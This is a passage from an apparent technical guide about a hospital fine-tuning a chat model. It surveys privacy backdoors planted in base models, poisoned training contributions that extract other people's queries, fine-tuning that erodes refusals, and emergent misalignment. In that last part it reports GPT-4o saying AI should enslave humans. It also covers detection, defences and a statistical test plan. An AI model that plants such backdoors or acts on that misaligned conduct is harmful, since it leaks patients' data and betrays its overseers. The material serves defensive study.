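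To capture more records, the supplier installs many such units and sets each to respond to a different small share of inputs. The supplier needs only a rough idea of what the private data look like, which it can get from similar public data. It can also target particular kinds of records, because a unit whose weights resemble a chosen example tends to capture records like it. If two records activate the same unit in one training step, the supplier recovers a mixture of both.

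### Data traps in full-size models

Feng and Tramèr put traps into two widely used transformers, the image model ViT-B/32 and the text model BERT. A transformer handles text token by token, so simple traps would collect single words from many documents. The researchers therefore built groups of units that activate together, one for each position in the same sentence.

They fine-tuned the image model on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object, and BERT on a set of about 5,500 short questions. They recovered dozens of training examples from the fine-tuned weights. The recovered images were small and grey but recognisable, and many of the questions were complete, sometimes with a few stray words at the end.

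The image model with traps classified 82.6% of test photographs correctly, compared with 95.0% for the clean model, partly because the traps took up four of its 12 layers. Feng and Tramèr suggest that a supplier could make up for the lost accuracy by hiding the traps in a larger model. They report only the fine-tuning runs in which the model remained useful, since a trap that fails to shut can ruin the model.

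These experiments differ from the hospital's project in several ways. The researchers trained classifiers, used full fine-tuning and left LoRA for future work. LoRA keeps the base weights fixed, so a trap of this design could not write to its own weights. The researchers also used plain gradient descent, whereas language-model teams more often use optimisers such as Adam. These rescale each weight's change separately, so the division above would no longer return the record.

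Most importantly, the supplier needs the finished weights. Feng and Tramèr recovered a training image using queries alone, but they did so from a very small network, by feeding it arbitrary numbers in place of real images. The hospital's interface accepts only text.

A simpler trap does work through queries. The supplier sets a unit to activate only for one chosen record, so that the unit changes during fine-tuning only if that record is in the data. The supplier can then tell whether the record was in the data by comparing the model's output scores for it before and after fine-tuning. This trap leaked nearly as much as differential privacy allows, so a loose epsilon gives little protection against a supplier the hospital does not trust.

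### Base models that make membership easier to detect

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, made membership inference more accurate without building any special units. Membership tests usually rely on the loss, which tends to be lower for members than for non-members. The supplier's aim is to widen that gap for a chosen set of target records. Before releasing the base model, the supplier trains it to lower

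α × (average loss on ordinary data) ± (1 − α) × (average loss on the targets),

where α sets the balance between keeping the model useful and preparing the attack.

With the minus sign, training raises the loss on every target. The victim's fine-tuning later lowers it again, but only for targets in the victim's data. This worked well on CLIP image models. Language models responded better to the plus sign, which makes the base model memorise all the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforces memorisation of the targets in the private data, while memorisation of the others weakens.

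The table shows the share of real members that the test identified when the researchers allowed it to mislabel 1% of non-members.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Clean base | Backdoored base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| CLIP | ImageNet (photographs) | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | Wikipedia text plus invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
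| GPT-Neo 125M | Wikipedia text plus records from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT | Hospital notes plus invented patient records | 2.4% | 93.3% |

The last row is closest to the hospital's case. ClinicalBERT is a small medical language model, and the notes came from MIMIC-IV, a database of real, de-identified hospital records. Each target linked an invented name to a rare disease. The test went from finding almost no members to finding nearly all of them.

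The figures for language models probably overstate the risk to an ordinary discharge note. The test with the public privacy dataset included each record ten times in the fine-tuning data, and repetition makes a record easier to memorise. The supplier must also have the candidate record, or something close to it, before releasing the base model. The supplier does not need every record, though: in the same test, the detection rate for similar records it had not targeted was still 66.4%, against 4.9% with a clean base model.

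The hospital's training method and the interface it provides both affect the detection rate. With LoRA, the backdoor raised the rate from 2.0% to 32.6%, a smaller increase than with full fine-tuning. When the researchers combined LoRA with 4-bit compression during training, the rate with the backdoor was only 4.9%, although the model also predicted ordinary text slightly worse. The rate was still 44.8% when the interface revealed only the five most likely next tokens and their probabilities.

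Quality tests would not have caught the backdoors in these language models. The supplier had also trained the backdoored ClinicalBERT on ordinary hospital notes, so before fine-tuning it had a lower loss on such notes than the clean version (1.42 compared with 5.01), and a hospital comparing the two would have preferred it.

### PreCurious

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed *PreCurious*, an attack that increases leakage from the whole fine-tuning dataset without needing a list of target records. It exploits the fact that a model memorises more of its training data the longer it trains. How much the model has memorised by the end depends on its starting point and on when the customer stops training.

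The supplier prepares the base model according to how the customer is likely to decide when to stop training. If the customer is likely to train for a fixed number of passes through the data, the supplier releases a model that has already had some training on similar text, so it learns the general patterns quickly and spends the remaining passes memorising individual records. If the customer is likely to stop when the model no longer improves on held-out examples, the supplier releases a model that learns slowly, so the customer trains for longer. The supplier can also publish recommended training settings that look normal but suit the attack.

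In the membership test, the supplier then compares the fine-tuned model with the prepared base model. This helps separate sentences that the fine-tuned model memorised from sentences that any model can predict easily.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of members the test found when it mislabelled only 0.01% of non-members, a limit 100 times stricter than the one Wen and colleagues used. The share rose from 0.52% to 68.33% on medical abstracts from PubMed, and from 2.58% to 92.84% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. It rose only from 0.30% to 2.40% on Enron company emails, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

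The supplier needs text similar to the private data to prepare the attack. A hospital can accidentally provide this text by publishing de-identified notes. Liu and colleagues found that these notes could help an attacker recover some of the removed details, even when the model was trained with differential privacy and a strict epsilon. They advise caution in releasing sanitised data, even when names have been thoroughly removed.

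### Recovering training queries through a chat interface

Membership tests need a candidate record and usually the model's output probabilities. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that the base model's supplier can recover training text without either, just by chatting with the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning data for chat models usually consist of user queries paired with the responses the model should give. The supplier trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a query from its training data that begins with a given word. The model learns a general link between the instruction and whatever queries it trained on, so after the customer fine-tunes it, the same instruction brings out the customer's queries instead of the supplier's. More than 99% of the customer queries in the experiments were absent from the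 supplier's data.

The supplier also trains the model to decline when it has seen no query beginning with the given word, which reduces the number of invented queries. To extract data, the supplier goes through a public list of common opening words and prompts the model many times with each. A query that the model returns word for word several times is more likely to be real.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and Llama models with 3 and 8 billion. The customer data were either 5,000 general instructions or 5,000 examples that mixed general and financial questions. At best, the supplier perfectly recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries when it knew nothing about the dataset and 94.9% when it knew the queries' opening words. The backdoor did not noticeably harm the models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a backdoored Llama 8B scored 61.4% and a clean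 one 60.4%.

The attack depends on computing the training loss over the query as well as the response, which teaches the model to reproduce the query. Teams may train this way without knowing it. Some training software computes the loss over the response only, but Zhang and colleagues found that several open-source frameworks also included the query by default, among them the version of Hugging Face's TRL library that they examined.

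To detect the backdoor, the researchers asked the model in ordinary words to repeat its training queries and checked whether it did so unusually well. They also tried fine-tuning for longer and adding differential privacy. None of these defences worked well without making the model much less useful. The supplier can also plant another hidden response that reveals which models on the internet descend from the backdoored one.

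Later experiments suggest that a supplier would recover less than the original study implied. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, repeated this attack on four models using mathematics and coding data, and recovered between 0.22% and 4.52% of the queries almost word for word. In four of the eight combinations of model and dataset, this was less than they could extract from a model with no backdoor. On the finance dataset from the original study, the rates were between 1.04% and 5.74%.

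Part of the gap may exist because the two teams measured success differently and because Furukawa and Oprea started from chat models. The hospital also starts from a chat model, so the lower figures may be closer to its situation. The 76.3% figure is best read as what a supplier can achieve under favourable conditions.

### Contributors who extract other people's data

Furukawa and Oprea ran this comparison because they had found another way to obtain training queries. Their attacker contributes a few examples to a shared training dataset, waits for the owner to fine-tune and deploy the model, and then asks it questions. The attacker has no influence over the base model.

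The poisoned examples look harmless. The attacker submits an ordinary question with its answer, plus a second example in which a request for a question on that topic receives the same question as its reply. Training on such pairs teaches the model to answer these requests with questions from its training data, including questions that other people contributed. Once the model is in use, the attacker requests questions on a long list of topics and collects the replies.

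The researchers tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 mathematics or coding examples. Adding 50 poisoned examples raised the share of other people's questions that the attacker recovered almost word for word from 2.38% to 8.84% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and from 1.90% to 5.85% for Llama 8B on mathematics and coding. The untuned models produced at most 0.51% of these questions, so lucky guesses explain little of the result. Adding more clean data did not dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples, the attacker recovered between about 6.5% and 7.5% of the questions from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the clean data grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

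A more restricted attacker can only chat with a company's existing model, which the company later retrains on its users' conversations. This attacker writes the requests but not the replies. In this setting, the recovery rate for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose modestly, from 2.38% to 3.49%. If the hospital saves staff conversations and uses them in a yearly update, staff who can only send queries also contribute to the training data.

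On the finance dataset, which mostly contains short, general questions, poisoning did not increase word-for-word recovery over clean fine-tuning for either Qwen model. An attacker is also less likely to recover a full discharge note than a full mathematics problem, because the note is much longer, but even a fragment that links a name to a diagnosis would be harmful.

### Which attacks the hospital faces

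The attacks differ in what the attacker needs once training is over, and in how far they depend on the hospital's own decisions.

| Attack | Access needed after training | Knowledge needed beforehand | Dependence on training choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps (Feng and Tramèr) | Finished weights | Rough idea of the data | Shown for classifiers with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent |
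| Membership backdoor (Wen and colleagues) | Queries that return probabilities | Candidate records, or similar ones | Weaker with LoRA |
| PreCurious (Liu and colleagues) | Queries | A dataset of similar text | Depends on when the customer stops training |
| Query recovery (Zhang and colleagues) | Queries that return text | Common opening words | Needs loss on the queries |
| Poisoned contributions (Furukawa and Oprea) | Many queries that return text | Subject of the data | Much weaker if the loss covers responses only |

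The hospital keeps its weights private, so data traps are a minor concern for now. They would matter more if it released the model or also trained a classifier, for example to assign billing codes to notes. A supplier who publishes a ready-made medical classifier can make the traps more reliable because it also controls the final layer. The two membership attacks are harder to carry out through an interface that returns only text.

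Of the supplier's attacks, query recovery best fits the hospital's case because it works on chat models of the same size and needs only text replies. The supplier would still need an accomplice or a stolen password to reach the interface, which only staff can use.

The poisoned-contribution attack is probably the more realistic danger, because a partner clinic that contributes notes may well get access to the finished model in return. A single dishonest employee there would then have everything the attack requires. In Furukawa and Oprea's direct comparison, poisoning also recovered more queries almost word for word than the supplier's backdoor did, on every model and dataset they tried.

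### Checking the base model

The first check is again the hash comparison from the previous section. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums for this comparison, and Liu and colleagues advise downloading only verified, official models. Neither measure helps when the attacker is the model's own provider, which is the case Zhang and colleagues studied.

If the hashes do not match, comparing the weights with a clean copy should expose the data traps of 2024, which replaced whole layers. Without a clean copy, the hospital can check whether the model performs worse than its size would suggest. This is weak evidence, because a larger model could hide the loss in performance.

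Unlike researchers who test public models, the hospital holds the private records, so it can measure how well the base model predicts each note before fine-tuning and compare the results with those of a trusted model. If the suspect model predicts some notes far better than the trusted one does, a supplier may have targeted those notes and made the model memorise them. If it predicts all the notes surprisingly well, it may have been trained on similar text. That can be innocent in a medical model, but it is also consistent with the first version of PreCurious.

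A trial fine-tune can test for leakage more directly. The hospital invents several hundred patient records and adds half of them to the trial data. It then fine-tunes the suspect model and a trusted model in the same way, and checks how well a membership test on each model distinguishes the added records from the held-out ones (a later section covers the scoring). The 66.4% rate for untargeted records suggests that the trial would reveal a membership backdoor if the invented records resembled the supplier's targets. It should also detect the general increase in leakage that PreCurious causes. It would miss a trap set for one person, as well as query recovery, which stays hidden until someone uses the secret instruction.

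### Checking the training set-up and the contributed data

Query recovery relies on the training software computing the loss on queries. Because the attack is so hard to detect, the hospital's best protection is to check whether its software does this and turn it off if the task allows. Furukawa and Oprea found that turning it off also weakened their own attack. With 100 poisoned examples, word-for-word recovery fell from 6.48% to 1.70% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, and from 6.07% to 0.77% for Llama 8B on mathematics and coding.

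The change protects only what is in the query. If the query holds a patient's test results and the response is the discharge note, the model still trains on every word of the note. A supplier could plausibly aim the same kind of backdoor at responses. If the hospital trains on whole notes as plain documents, the change offers no protection because there is no query to leave out.

The hospital should also choose its own training settings rather than copy those recommended by an unfamiliar supplier. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring memorisation during training, even when the usual validation results look normal. The hospital can use the invented records for this too. If the model starts predicting the half included in training much better than the half left out, and its performance on real held-out notes has stopped improving, further training mostly adds leakage.

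Filtering the contributed data is unreliable. Furukawa and Oprea tried three anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge on a dataset with 100 poisoned examples. The best detector found about 39% of them, and nearly two-thirds of the examples it flagged were clean. The judge found about 4%. Most of the other configurations found none, because the poisoned examples are well written, on topic and harmless in content.

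These filters scored each example separately, but the poison in this attack comes in pairs. The hospital could search for responses that closely match a query elsewhere in the dataset, particularly one from the same contributor. An attacker who knew about this search could reword one half of each pair, though it is unknown how rewording would affect the attack. A request for a typical pneumonia note, followed by such a note, would also look normal in a dataset of discharge notes.

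Limits on queries may therefore protect data better than filters. Furukawa and Oprea collected an average of 100 replies for each of several hundred topics, or tens of thousands in total. When they collected ten times as many from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of mathematics questions they recovered rose to 19.31%. No doctor needs that many replies, so a daily limit for each account would slow the attack, and the hospital's logs would show the same kind of request repeated across many topics.

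## Measuring how far fine-tuning weakened refusals and wider conduct

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it to. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that a handful of harmful training examples was enough to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model that OpenAI then let customers fine-tune. In a later summary, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) put the number as low as ten in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets weakened refusals, though to a lesser extent.

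The harmless datasets are closer to the hospital's case, since the hospital trains its model on ordinary discharge notes. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, but experiments published in 2026 found the same weakness in newer ones, including chat models the same size as the hospital's.

### Harmless text data

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions with answers. They gave each model the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and used another language model to judge the replies. They also tested versions that had first received extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The table gives the attack success rate, here the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

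| Model | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
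| Qwen, 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

Extra safety training brought the rate to zero but gave little lasting protection. A second public dataset, Dolly, had a similar effect to Alpaca.

Full fine-tuning also damaged the models in other ways. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, when guessing among the four options would score about 25%. A hospital would notice the damage and probably not use the model. The LoRA result is more worrying in practice because Llama still scored 65.3% on MMLU after 5,000 examples, so it would have seemed normal in ordinary tests, yet it answered almost half of the harmful requests.

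Results for the same kind of data can differ widely between studies. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of refusals in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though harmful data did more damage. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also used LoRA, training Llama 3.2 3B on 1,000 GSM8K problems, and found an attack success rate of only 3%. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the clean Llama 3B became much less safe after training on mathematics. These studies used different test prompts and training settings, so the hospital can't simply look up the likely effect of its own training in published results.

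### Harmless audio data

Roh and colleagues studied three models that accept spoken questions. Each has an encoder, which turns sound into numbers, followed by a language model. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the language model with LoRA on recordings of factual questions about subjects such as history and science. They selected the recordings at random, or chose those closest to or furthest from a set of harmful spoken requests, measuring closeness by wording, sound or both.

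The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, which the researchers converted to speech. The ranges cover training on 25%, 50% and 75% of the recordings.

| Model | Before | Random recordings | Closest recordings, worst result | Recordings furthest in wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 2.9–32.7 | 87.1 | 0.2–3.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9–24.6 | 32.1 | 2.3–3.3 |
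| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2–12.3 | 37.7 | 1.7–9.6 |

A person checking the recordings would have found nothing wrong with them, but one encoder placed a question about when the polio vaccine was developed closest to a request for hacking instructions. General ability barely changed. One Kimi-Audio model that answered 65.6% of the harmful requests lost only 5.3 percentage points on a reasoning test.

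The 87.1% result is an extreme case. On a second set of harmful requests, the same model answered 26.3%, up from 14.2% before training. When the researchers added café noise to the training recordings, the share of AdvBench requests answered fell to 1.0%. Small changes in the data or the test can alter the result greatly, which is a good reason to use more than one set of harmful requests.

If the hospital later adds spoken dictation, it will also have to test with speech. Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on the same selected questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. Training on the recordings raised the model's attack success rate on spoken requests to 20.2%, while training on the transcripts lowered it to 2.1%.

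### Harmless questions that the model used to refuse

Chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions because the wording sounds dangerous. Wang and colleagues studied fine-tuning on such questions paired with ordinary, helpful answers. Each example is harmless but trains the model to answer where it would have refused. They call the effect safety offset learning, because the model can also become more willing to answer requests that really are harmful.

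They trained three models with LoRA on 1,000 examples. A judge model scored the models' answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Ordinary Alpaca examples | Harmless questions chosen to draw refusals | Openly harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.04 | 2.56 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.13 | 2.82 | 4.64 |
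| Qwen3 4B | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.59 |

Fine-tuning raised the share of AdvBench requests that Llama 3.1 8B did not refuse from 1% to 94%. An automatic content filter flagged none of the training examples that caused this increase, but it flagged 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca examples, which did almost no harm.

In another experiment, the researchers kept the answers fixed and varied the share of questions that the model initially refused. As that share rose from 6% to 88% across four small datasets, the average score after training rose from 1.07 to 2.03.

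However, a high initial refusal rate did not guarantee a high attack success rate after training. The model initially refused 94% of the questions in one dataset and 91% in another, but after training the attack success rates were 5% and 69%, respectively. In the first dataset, the feature that caused the refusals was easy to recognise, so the model could learn to ignore it and otherwise refuse as before. The second dataset had no such easily recognised feature. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the large differences are more reliable than the exact figures.

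Medical data may well contain such questions, for example about overdoses, poisons or drugs that people misuse. The hospital can check by giving its training requests to the base model before fine-tuning and counting the refusals. A few refusals are probably not a concern. After fine-tuning on a 1,000-example dataset, Llama 3.2 3B had an attack success rate of 11% when such questions made up 10% of the data, 15% when they made up 50%, and 72% when they made up 90%.

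### Why refusals are so easy to lose

Guo and colleagues argue that refusals depend on a narrow mechanism in the model's last layers. Their argument uses a standard approximation. If fine-tuning changes the weights by a small amount Δ, the model's responses to harmful requests move away from its original refusals by about

½ ΔᵀFΔ = ½ Σ λᵢdᵢ².

Here F is a matrix that measures how sensitive the refusals are to changes in the weights. The right-hand side splits Δ into directions, where dᵢ is how far the weights move in direction i and λᵢ is the sensitivity in that direction. Moving the weights by 0.1 contributes 0.5 in a direction with a sensitivity of 100, but only 0.005 in a direction with a sensitivity of 1. If a few directions have very high sensitivity, a small change in those directions can undo refusals while leaving most other abilities alone.

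On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, sensitivity in one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions. However, the rise may partly result from the lost refusals, because the calculation uses the gradient of the refusal's probability, which tends to grow when the model gives refusals a lower probability.

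The researchers also copied the last layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it began its answer. This restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. The result is weak evidence about where the damage lies. The model computes its next word directly from those activations, so copying them would restore most of the original behaviour wherever the change had occurred.

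A related explanation is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, so fine-tuning only has to change the opening. Guo and colleagues tested this by making fine-tuned Llama models start every answer with a fixed apology. The attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1% for the version with 10,000 extra safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% for the version with 256. The opening therefore matters a great deal but does not fully determine whether the model complies. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that trains a model to refuse first and then comply.

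Other researchers blame harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, either in content or in how they change the weights. The audio results support this, because the recordings closest to harmful ones usually did more damage than random ones. To test this in text, Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights was least like that of harmful data. After training on them, standard Llama answered 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. A second selection method gave a rate of 66.7%, and it did slightly worse than random selection on the version of Llama with 10,000 extra safety examples. Resemblance to harmful data therefore makes the damage worse, but refusals can also collapse after training on examples that don't resemble it.

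Optimiser settings may also be responsible. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Guo and colleagues, attribute much of the loss to aggressive training, such as overly large steps. The drop in Llama's MMLU score suggests that Guo and colleagues also trained aggressively. They used only one learning rate for each training method, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the loss gentler training would have avoided.

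These explanations are compatible. In the formula above, the optimiser settings affect the size of Δ and the training examples affect its direction, while the narrow mechanism determines how much damage a given Δ does. This would also explain why LoRA, which restricts Δ, protected refusals well with 100 examples and less well with 5,000. (The next section covers training methods that preserve refusals.)

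### Whether the model still recognises harm

A model may answer a harmful request because it can no longer detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. The second problem is easier to repair, because the repair only has to restore the link between detecting harm and refusing.

Guo and colleagues found signs of the second in text models. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible next words. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of words that begin a refusal still rose in the later layers, but the scores of words that begin a compliant answer rose more. The effect of the fixed apology also suggests this, because an apology contains no information about which requests are harmful. So does the finding that ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples.

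Roh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for audio models. They believe that text models lose both recognition and refusal, but Guo and colleagues' results contradict this. After Audio Flamingo 3 was trained on three-quarters of the recordings, a measure of its internal refusal signal fell from about 186 to about 8. The measure is unreliable for Qwen2.5-Omni because it compares 519 refused requests with the single request that the original model answered.

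Adding a written instruction to refuse harmful requests cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 65.6% to 0% in one Kimi-Audio model, and to below 1% in the other two audio models. Unless the instruction also made them refuse harmless requests, the models must still have been able to recognize harmful ones. The weaker refusal signal does not show that this ability survived, and neither does the fixed encoder, which only guarantees that the language model receives the same description of the sound.

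The models probably still recognise much of the harm. Roh and colleagues recommend testing recognition and refusal separately. The hospital could ask its model to label each request in a mixed set as harmful or harmless, then compare the labels with how the model responds when given the same requests directly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change conduct unrelated to refusals. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in Nature, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave disturbing answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that someone unhappy with her husband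 hire a killer.

The researchers measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They asked each question many times, removed incoherent answers, and had GPT-4o score the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in everyday use.

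They also trained control models to find out which feature of the data mattered. They trained one on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but in conversations where the user had asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned. The researchers therefore suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the answers, which looks malicious only when the flaw is inserted without telling the user.

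Another control model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so readily but did not show the same broad misalignment. The insecure-code model was broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests. A hospital that tests only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

The format of the questions also affected how often the models gave misaligned answers. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 14,927 number sequences that a model had produced under instructions to be evil, many of which contained numbers with bad associations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers most often when the questions had the same structure as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in code also raised the rate and exposed misalignment in some models that had seemed normal.

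### Other models, replications and doubts

The effect extends beyond GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers about 50% of the time in the newer GPT-4.1, lower rates in GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, and some misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They also found it in a version of the Qwen model that had received no chat or safety training, so safety training is not the cause. The rates for that version are uncertain because it answered everything in code, and they had trouble separating insecure code from misaligned content.

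Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data. Betley and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and found misalignment rates of up to 40%. Those models had 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally had higher rates. Betley and colleagues found almost no effect in weaker models, so the risk for an 8-billion-parameter model probably depends on the data.

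A possible cause is that one set of internal features drives many kinds of bad conduct. *Persona features control emergent misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger during training on insecure code and then activated on unrelated questions. Other researchers have reduced misalignment by suppressing similar features. It remains unclear how training on one narrow task strengthens these features.

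These results call for caution for several reasons. Most of the training sets were at least partly machine-written, and it is not clear how often data from real work would have the same effect. One experiment with incorrect answers written by people did produce broad misalignment, but mostly together with incoherence. A language model judged the main results. Betley and colleagues say that their questions may not predict whether a model would cause harm in practice.

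Notes written by competent doctors are very different from these datasets, so ordinary training at the hospital is unlikely to cause emergent misalignment. Poisoned training answers like those of Yang, Jin and colleagues, which were also bad medical advice, are a more plausible cause. However, the poisoned answers might have to make up most of the data. With insecure code, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were bad.

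### The before-and-after test

To find out what fine-tuning changed, the hospital gives the same prompts to the base model and the fine-tuned model. It should choose the prompts before training and keep them out of the training data. It should also use the same system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) and sampling settings for both models. Otherwise, a difference in the answers might have nothing to do with the training.

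The evidence above suggests four sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Problem they can reveal |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests on general subjects, from at least two public sets | Loss of refusals |
| Harmful requests about medicine | Loss of refusals close to the hospital's own task |
| Open-ended questions unrelated to medicine | Emergent misalignment |
| Harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous | Excessive refusal |

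The last set is necessary because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests. Wang and colleagues trained a model to give one fixed refusal. Its attack success rate was 0%, but it also refused all 200 harmless instructions in a separate test. A version trained on more varied refusals also had an attack success rate of 0%, and it refused 66.5% of the harmless instructions, compared with 3.0% for the original model. The hospital would want to know if fine-tuning had stopped its model from telling a doctor the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol.

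Because format affects emergent misalignment, the hospital should ask some of the open-ended questions in the layout of its discharge notes as well as in ordinary conversation. It should also run the refusal tests both with its own system prompt and without one. The first result describes what staff will see. The second shows how much the model's safety depends on an instruction that someone with a copy of the weights could simply leave out. (Such a person could also remove the refusals deliberately, which matters for the decision about release.)

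The hospital then has to decide which answers count as failures. The quickest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" and count every answer without one as a success for the attacker. This can exaggerate the danger, because an answer without a refusal may still be useless or harmless. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, this method gave an attack success rate of 96%, but the average harm score was 1.90 out of 5. It can also miss danger, because it counts an answer as a refusal if the model apologises and then complies.

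A language model that reads the whole answer is a better judge, provided that the hospital uses the same version and instructions throughout. The hospital should mix the answers from the two models and hide which model wrote each one. People then need to check the judge by reading every answer it marked as harmful and a random sample of the rest. If the judge wrongly marks 3% of refusals as harmful, it will add about six false failures to every 200 answers, a large error when the true number of failures is small.

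### A worked example

Suppose the hospital tries 200 harmful prompts. The base model answers 2 of them, or 1%, and the fine-tuned model answers 18, or 9%. Another 200 prompts of the same kind would have given slightly different numbers, so the hospital calculates a 95% interval for each rate. The simplest formula gives a negative lower limit for the base model. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

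where p is the observed rate, n is the number of prompts and z is 1.96. For the fine-tuned model, p = 0.09 and n = 200, which gives

(0.0996 ± 0.0408) / 1.0192,

or about 5.8% to 13.8%. The interval for the base model is about 0.3% to 3.6%. The two intervals don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase.

Since both models received the same prompts, the hospital can also compare them prompt by prompt. If the 18 prompts the fine-tuned model answered include the 2 that the base model answered, then 16 prompts changed from refusal to answer and none changed the other way. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3 times in 100,000. Even if the 18 prompts include neither of those 2, then 18 changed from refusal to answer and 2 changed the other way, and a split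 at least that uneven would occur about 4 times in 10,000.

A smaller test could easily have missed the problem. With only 20 prompts, a model that answers 9% of harmful requests would refuse all of them about 15% of the time. Even if a model refuses all 200 prompts, the interval for the share of harmful requests it answers extends to about 1.9%. These intervals apply only to prompts like the ones in the test and do not account for the judge's mistakes.

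One answer per prompt may also be too few, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. If the model complies with a request 5% of the time, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of revealing it. The hospital can ask each question several times, but it should still treat the 200 prompts as the sample when it calculates the interval, because repeated answers to one prompt are not independent.

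The rate does not measure how serious the failures are. Eighteen answers that repeat general facts from an encyclopaedia would matter less than one usable set of instructions for poisoning a patient, so a clinician and a security specialist should read every failed answer. The hospital should also repeat the test after every later round of training, since a result for one set of weights does not carry over to the next.

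## Choosing a training method that preserves refusals

The hospital wants its model to learn to write discharge notes and still refuse harmful requests. Research on this problem often mixes two aims. One is to help an honest developer keep refusals during fine-tuning. The other is to stop a hostile person who has the weights from removing them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss of safeguards accidental tampering in the first case and malicious tampering in the second. Most of the remedies below serve only the first aim, because they rely on the developer to add safety data or accept a limit on training, and a hostile person will do neither.

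### Adding safety examples to the data

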